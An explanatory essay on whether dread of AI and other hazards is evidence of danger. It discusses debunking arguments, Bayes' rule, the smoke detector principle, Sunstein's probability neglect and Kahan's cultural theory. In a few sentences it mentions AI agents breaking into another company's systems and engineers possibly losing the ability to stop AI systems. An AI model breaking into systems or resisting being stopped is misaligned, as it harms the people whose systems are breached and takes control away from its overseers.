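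Researchers could begin with hazards whose harm can be measured every year. Each January they could ask several thousand people how much they dread 50 such hazards, from floods and influenza to data breaches, and how likely each is to exceed a certain level of harm by December. Scoring the answers would show whether people who feel more dread estimate probabilities less accurately, and whether a rise in someone's dread from one year to the next tends to precede a rise in the harm. Such a study could reveal a lot about floods and influenza but might reveal little about extinction, since accuracy on short-range questions in the tournament was not associated with any particular view of existential risk.

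## Does explaining a fear discredit it?

A friend tells the nurse in Rotterdam that she dreads AI only because she feels powerless. Philosophers call this a debunking explanation. The friend accounts for her belief in order to show that it is unsupported. In full, the argument might run:

1. The nurse dreads AI because she feels powerless.
2. She would feel powerless whether or not AI were dangerous.
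3. So she would dread AI whether or not it were dangerous.
4. So her dread is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

The philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form of debunking arguments in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). One premise is a claim about what causes a belief, and another is that this cause would operate whether or not the belief were true.

The second premise is doubtful here, because the danger is partly a loss of control. If engineers were losing the ability to stop AI systems, the nurse would probably hear about it and feel more powerless. The third step also works only if powerlessness is the sole cause of her dread. But if reading about a break-in by AI agents added to her dread, she would have felt less if the break-in had never happened.

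Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that AI isn't dangerous. People often add that conclusion as a fifth step, which commits the genetic fallacy of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. An unreliable source is not evidence for or against a claim. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its tail, and although daydreams are poor evidence about molecules, benzene is a ring.

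*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes close to taking the fifth step. The writer attributes extreme fears of AI partly to a perceived loss of control, paranoia, obsessive thinking and researchers' need for funding, and concludes that these fears may reveal more about human psychology than about AI. The essay has no data on whether people who fear AI are more likely than others to have these traits. The writer also points out that many people who fear AI worry about climate change and economic collapse. That could indicate a gloomy temperament, but anyone who doubts that governments can cooperate also has a reason to worry about all three dangers, because each is worse without cooperation.

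Much of the essay's case depends on a separate claim about evidence, that nuclear war was an observable danger while fears of rogue AI are speculative. That claim is weaker now that AI agents have broken into another company's systems, though a break-in is far less serious than extinction. One reader objected that AI wouldn't have to threaten extinction to justify worry, because societies have collapsed before and a merely disruptive AI could do great harm if it upset politics and trade.

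### How much evidence is dread?

Powerlessness could explain most of someone's dread while real danger explains the rest. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence of danger the dread provides. Suppose that the nurse, leaving her feelings aside, gives a new technology a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous, and that people like her come to dread 80% of dangerous technologies and 60% of harmless ones.

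Out of 1,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous and people dread 80 of them. The other 900 are harmless and people dread 540 of those. A dreaded technology is therefore dangerous in 80 cases out of 620, or about 13%. If people dreaded only 10% of harmless technologies, the figure would be 80 out of 170, or about 47%. The same method gives the chance of danger when people feel calm:

| Harmless technologies that people dread | Chance of danger if they feel dread | Chance of danger if they feel calm |
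|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 47% | 2% |

In the first row, the debunking argument succeeds completely. Dread is equally common whether or not there is danger, so it leaves the nurse at 10%, where she started. Dread would take her below 10% only if people dreaded harmless things more often than dangerous ones. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for AI, since no study seems to have compared people's dread with their accuracy.

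Debunking her dread also doesn't affect other evidence about the technology. Suppose it fails a safety test that dangerous technologies are nine times as likely to fail as harmless ones. Her odds that it is dangerous rise from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%, whatever the source of her dread. She can count her dread as well if it was independent of the test. If people dread 60% of harmless technologies, that raises the probability to about 57%. But if she dreads the technology because she read about the test, she would be counting the same evidence twice by including her dread.

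The 10% in this calculation is an assumption. If the nurse arrived at it by asking herself how frightened she was, a good debunking argument should make her reconsider it too. The same applies to estimates she borrows from experts, whose views may also reflect their temperaments and careers. An explanation of why experts hold a view matters little when anyone can repeat their test, but it matters more for estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, which depend heavily on judgment.

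### Why frequent false alarms can be good policy

An alarm that often goes off for nothing isn't necessarily faulty. Engineers make smoke alarms sensitive enough to react to burnt toast because missing a fire would be much worse (Johnson, 2013).

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle and applies it to the body's defenses, including pain, vomiting and anxiety. Let p be the chance of danger, C the loss from taking a precaution and L the loss it would prevent. Taking the precaution means losing C for certain, while skipping it means losing p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p is greater than C/L.

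In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) imagines someone hearing a noise that a lion might have made. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 escapes are unnecessary.

The number of false alarms also depends on how well an animal can distinguish danger from noise. Nesse's earlier paper *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* works through a case in which real dangers and harmless noises are equally common, and missing a danger does ten times as much harm as responding. The signs of danger are typically two standard deviations stronger than the harmless ones. The best policy is to respond to 98.6% of the dangers and 57.9% of the harmless noises, so about 37% of responses are false alarms. Better information would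 allow fewer false alarms without more missed dangers.

The nurse can use the same rule. Suppose moving her fuse box upstairs costs €200 and would prevent €10,000 of flood damage. C/L is 2%, so the work is worth the money if she thinks there is a 3% chance of a flood while she owns the house. If it would prevent only half the damage, C/L rises to 4%, and the work is no longer worth the money at her 3% estimate.

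In the first case, she is right both to move the fuse box and to think there will probably be no flood. The rule justifies acting on a 3% chance but gives her no reason to raise the estimate. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, illustrate this distinction with a winnower, a machine that blows chaff away from grain. A farmer who minds losing wheat more than keeping some chaff will turn the blower down, which leaves more chaff in the grain without giving the farmer any false beliefs about wheat.

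Cautious behavior is a poor guide to what someone believes. McKay and Efferson show that people may act more cautiously because they think danger is more likely, because they think missing a danger would do more harm, or because they have become more certain that missing a danger and reacting to a false alarm differ in how much harm they do. Two people at the same march against AI may put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 90%.

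Evolution might still have made people cautious by giving them exaggerated beliefs. McKay and Efferson consider this the new claim in error management theory, which applies similar reasoning to human thinking. The claim depends on minds having a limited ability to form accurate beliefs. If it is true, the nurse's sense that a flood is likely may already include a safety margin, and she shouldn't add another. If the real chance is 1% but feels like 5%, she would pay for the fuse box because her estimate is above the 2% threshold, even though the real chance is below it.

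### When the precaution is dangerous

The principle works best when precautions use few resources and carry little risk. Nesse points out that a higher fever may fight an infection better but can cause seizures above a certain temperature, so too much fever may be worse than too little. He also suspects that cities are wrong to ban parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a particular day is below 1 in 100,000, and parking meters there could raise money for the fire department.

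Suppose evacuating part of Rotterdam would kill 50 people, mainly hospital patients and drivers, and a flood would kill 1,000 people if everyone stayed. Evacuating saves lives on average only if the chance of a flood is above 50/1,000, or 5%. At 2%, evacuating would kill 50 people to save an average of 20. Repeated false alarms would also make people less likely to leave next time.

For a global catastrophe, L is so large that C/L is almost zero, and the rule seems to justify nearly any precaution against nearly any danger. Nesse compares the smoke detector principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Both arguments become unreliable when the action could also cause something terrible. A government that speeds up its AI research because it dreads a rival's might lower the chance of one catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points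 and raise the chance of another by 0.2. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the policy increases the expected harm however large L is.

Lasting dread also does more harm than a brief false alarm. Running from a noise uses 100 calories, while the nurse has slept badly for months. Nesse suggests that one panic attack can make another more likely, because people react to it as if they had narrowly escaped a predator. He thinks doctors can often relieve a defensive response safely when other defenses are adequate. The storm surge barrier protects Rotterdam whether or not the nurse sleeps, so her doctor can treat her insomnia without putting the city at risk.

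### Mistakes or values?

Governments have to decide whether to follow public fears that experts think are exaggerated. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a legal scholar's review of Slovic's research on how people rate hazards, concluded that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible laws will follow statistical evidence rather than public fear.

A year later, Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. His clearest evidence was an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a study that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

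| Possible outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People facing the shock may have wanted to avoid the wait as well as the shock, which could explain why its probability seems to have hardly mattered to them. Suppose someone would pay $7 to avoid waiting for a possible shock, whatever its probability, and $3 to avoid the shock itself. If they weighed the probabilities perfectly, they would pay 7 + 0.01 × 3 = $7.03 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and 7 + 0.99 × 3 = $9.97 to avoid a 99% chance, almost exactly what people offered. Sunstein himself observes that some people refuse to fly because they expect to be anxious on the plane.

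He also ran his own experiment, asking 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average amount rose by 173%, from about $71 to $194. When the question described the cancer in gruesome detail, the same increase in risk raised the average by only 81%, from about $133 to $241. Both increases were far smaller than standard economic theory predicts. The difference between the two percentages was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that emotion made the students neglect probability more.

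Other research cited by Sunstein compared nuclear waste, which outraged people, with radon, which didn't. Even when the risks were identical, people saw the waste as a greater threat and were more willing to act against it. Outrage had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that such emotions lead people to exaggerate the benefits of precautions, and that the resulting overreactions do harm.

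Slovic interpreted the public's fears more generously. He thought people have good reasons to care about consent, control and fairness as well as deaths, and that experts and the public should each respect what the other understands. Sunstein accepts part of this, and thinks, for example, that governments should pay special attention to risks that fall mainly on poor people. But he attributes much of the disagreement between experts and the public to probability neglect and ignorance of the facts.

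Some choices can be either mistaken or reasonable, depending on the reason for them. Suppose a city can spend its safety budget on preventing ten deaths a year from home boilers or six from a factory's chemical leaks. Residents who would spend it on the factory because they think the leaks kill more people are mistaken. Others may know both figures and still choose the factory because its owners are endangering people who never agreed to the risk. The nuclear waste study contains both kinds of response. If two risks are equal, it is a mistake to think one is more likely to kill, but someone may reasonably be keener to stop the one a company has imposed.

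The legal scholar Dan Kahan developed a third view with Slovic and others in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of a later book by Sunstein. They argued that people form views of risk that reflect and reinforce their cultural outlook. Someone who values equality and distrusts big business may find it natural to dread climate change, while someone who values free enterprise may find it natural to stay calm.

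In this theory, according to Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), emotion helps people perceive which position on a risk best fits their values, which they couldn't do by calculation alone. Kahan therefore objects to handing decisions about risk to experts who are insulated from politics. *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), a blog post defending the same theory, grants that experts know more about the size of risks but denies that they have special knowledge of what kind of society the law should promote.

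In his reply, *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein argued that letting moral and political commitments shape one's beliefs about facts is a failure of reasoning. Kahan and Slovic answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that cultural outlooks also affect experts' assessments, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing the public's views as errors.

Sunstein has the stronger argument about facts. The sea will rise by the same amount whether the people of Rotterdam value equality or free enterprise. If Kahan is right about where fears come from, he has supplied a new debunking explanation, since people would dread whatever offends their values whether or not it was likely to hurt them. But Kahan and Slovic have a strong case about what to do with the facts. An engineer can estimate the chance of a flood but has no special authority to decide how much other people should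 pay to reduce it or who should live behind the weakest dike.

### When does fear fit its object?

Several philosophers think fear can be correct or incorrect, much as a belief can. Kahan draws on Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions are judgments of value. On her account, someone who values her own or another person's well-being judges accurately when she fears a threat to it, and would be missing something about her situation if she felt nothing.

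Christine Tappolet, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), compares emotions to perceptions. To be afraid of a dog is to experience it as fearsome, and the fear fits if the dog really is. People can trust this experience, as they trust their eyesight, unless they have a reason not to. A successful debunking explanation would give the nurse a reason not to trust her fear, but the fear would still fit if AI turned out to be dangerous.

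In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), Sabine Roeser argues that emotions can draw attention to moral aspects of a risk that statistics leave out, such as whether people consented to it. Her argument supports Slovic's side, though she accepts that emotions can mislead and that people should examine them critically. So even if the nurse's dread is a poor reason to think AI will kill her, it may be a good reason to ask who decided to build AI.

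Charlie Kurth's *The Anxious Mind* (2018) treats anxiety as a response to uncertainty about a possible threat or a difficult choice. Anxiety can be useful because it prompts people to stop, gather information and think again. The nurse's anxiety about advanced AI seems to fit her situation, since experts disagree enormously about the danger. But it is useful only if it leads her to learn something, and after months of reading the same alarming news at midnight, it may no longer do so.

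Whether fear fits a danger is also separate from whether it helps. Someone halfway across a tightrope is in real danger, so fear fits, but trembling makes a fall more likely. Philosophers have had less success in saying how likely a danger must be before fear fits it. Nearly everyone would agree that a 50% chance of dying tomorrow is fearsome and a one-in-a-billion chance isn't, but many of the disputed dangers lie in between.

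### Dread as a bodily problem

Some people who explain fear of AI psychologically have felt it themselves. Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills and had close ties to researchers worried about AI, and later described using fear of the end of the world like an addictive drug. In a 2022 LessWrong essay called "Here's the exit", Valentine argued that many people who dread AI are suffering from an older, more personal pain, and that they look for a story that would justify the distress in their bodies and find a good one in AI. Thinking constantly about AI then distracts them from the pain without removing it. The essay recommends that they gradually learn to notice what they feel in their bodies, and consider what to do about AI only once they are "sober".

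Valentine did not deny that AI might be dangerous, and so avoided the simplest version of the genetic fallacy. Valentine's main argument was that a racing heart prepares people to act in the next few minutes. If nothing they do in that time will affect their survival, their bodies are reacting to a situation they aren't in.

This seems right about whether panic is useful but wrong about whether it is accurate. A woman who has just learned she has cancer may feel her heart race even though her treatment doesn't start for two weeks. The adrenaline won't help her, but she hasn't misunderstood her situation.

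One reader offered another counterexample, in which a person is locked in a room without water and the door has a five-digit combination lock. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one per second would take nearly 28 hours, and the person would die of thirst in a few days. No single minute matters much, but the danger is real and urgent. Another reader replied that steady work, rather than panic, would open the door.

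Many readers recognized themselves in the essay, and some described serious breakdowns. One reader knew two people who had focused their anxiety on the environment, which kept them from looking for its real cause. Another had worried for years about nuclear war and environmental collapse, and eventually decided that the underlying problem was fear of death. These stories suggest that the same distress can move from one threat to another, although the last story points more to fear of death than to powerlessness as the source.

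Other readers felt no such distress and still thought AI would probably wipe out humanity. Their replies are good evidence against the essay's explanation as a general account of belief in AI risk, because bodily distress can't explain the beliefs of people who don't feel it. The replies can't show how common either group is, since people chose whether to comment.

Several readers objected that the argument was too general because someone could use it to dismiss any strong concern, from climate change to a football team. The essay also attributed readers' wish for an answer about the real AI problem to their addiction, which makes it hard to disagree without seeming to confirm the diagnosis.

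Participants also disagreed about whether people must deal with their fear before they can do useful work. One reply pointed out that people have done a great deal of important work while frightened. Another suggested giving the same research problem to two groups, one full of dread and one calm, to see which made more progress. The comparison would show whether dread helps people solve problems, but not whether AI is dangerous.

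### Explaining calm

The friend's argument applies equally to the nurse's untroubled colleague. Suppose the colleague is calm about floods because there hasn't been one for 30 years. If those years would probably have passed without a flood even with unsafe dikes, the colleague's calm is weak evidence that the dikes are safe.

How weak this evidence is depends on how often the dikes fail. If unsafe dikes fail once in 100 years on average and safe ones once in 1,000, the chance of 30 dry years is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, with unsafe dikes and 0.999³⁰, or 97%, with safe ones. Someone who first thought the dikes equally likely to be safe or unsafe should still put the probability that they are unsafe at 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.97), or 43%. The dry years justify slightly more confidence in the dikes than before, but perhaps much less than the colleague has.

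Probability neglect can produce calm as well as dread, because people may treat a small chance as no chance. Sunstein describes a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million. Someone who makes three trips a day for 60 years will make about 65,700 trips and have about a 1.6% chance of dying on one of them.

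Denial is harder to recognize from the outside. Sunstein suggests that people sometimes treat risks as insignificant to avoid the anxiety of admitting them. He quotes a sociologist who studied flood survivors and thought that people ordinarily share an illusion of safety to stay sane. But a calm person isn't necessarily denying anything. One reader of "Here's the exit" believed that the danger from AI was real and wondered whether feeling so little fear was a sign of self-deception. The reader tried picturing the catastrophe and felt something closer to quiet sadness than panic.

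Self-interest can also cause a belief. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company has a financial motive to believe that its systems are safe, and might believe it even if they weren't. The engineer's confidence is therefore poor evidence of safety. But concluding from this motive that the systems are dangerous would be the genetic fallacy again, as would dismissing a safety researcher's warnings because the researcher needs funding.

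In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests getting complacent people to take precautions by reminding them of real disasters and directing their attention to the worst case. This may well persuade the colleague to buy flood insurance. But it works by making people think less about probability, so it could just as easily persuade them to insure against a negligible risk.
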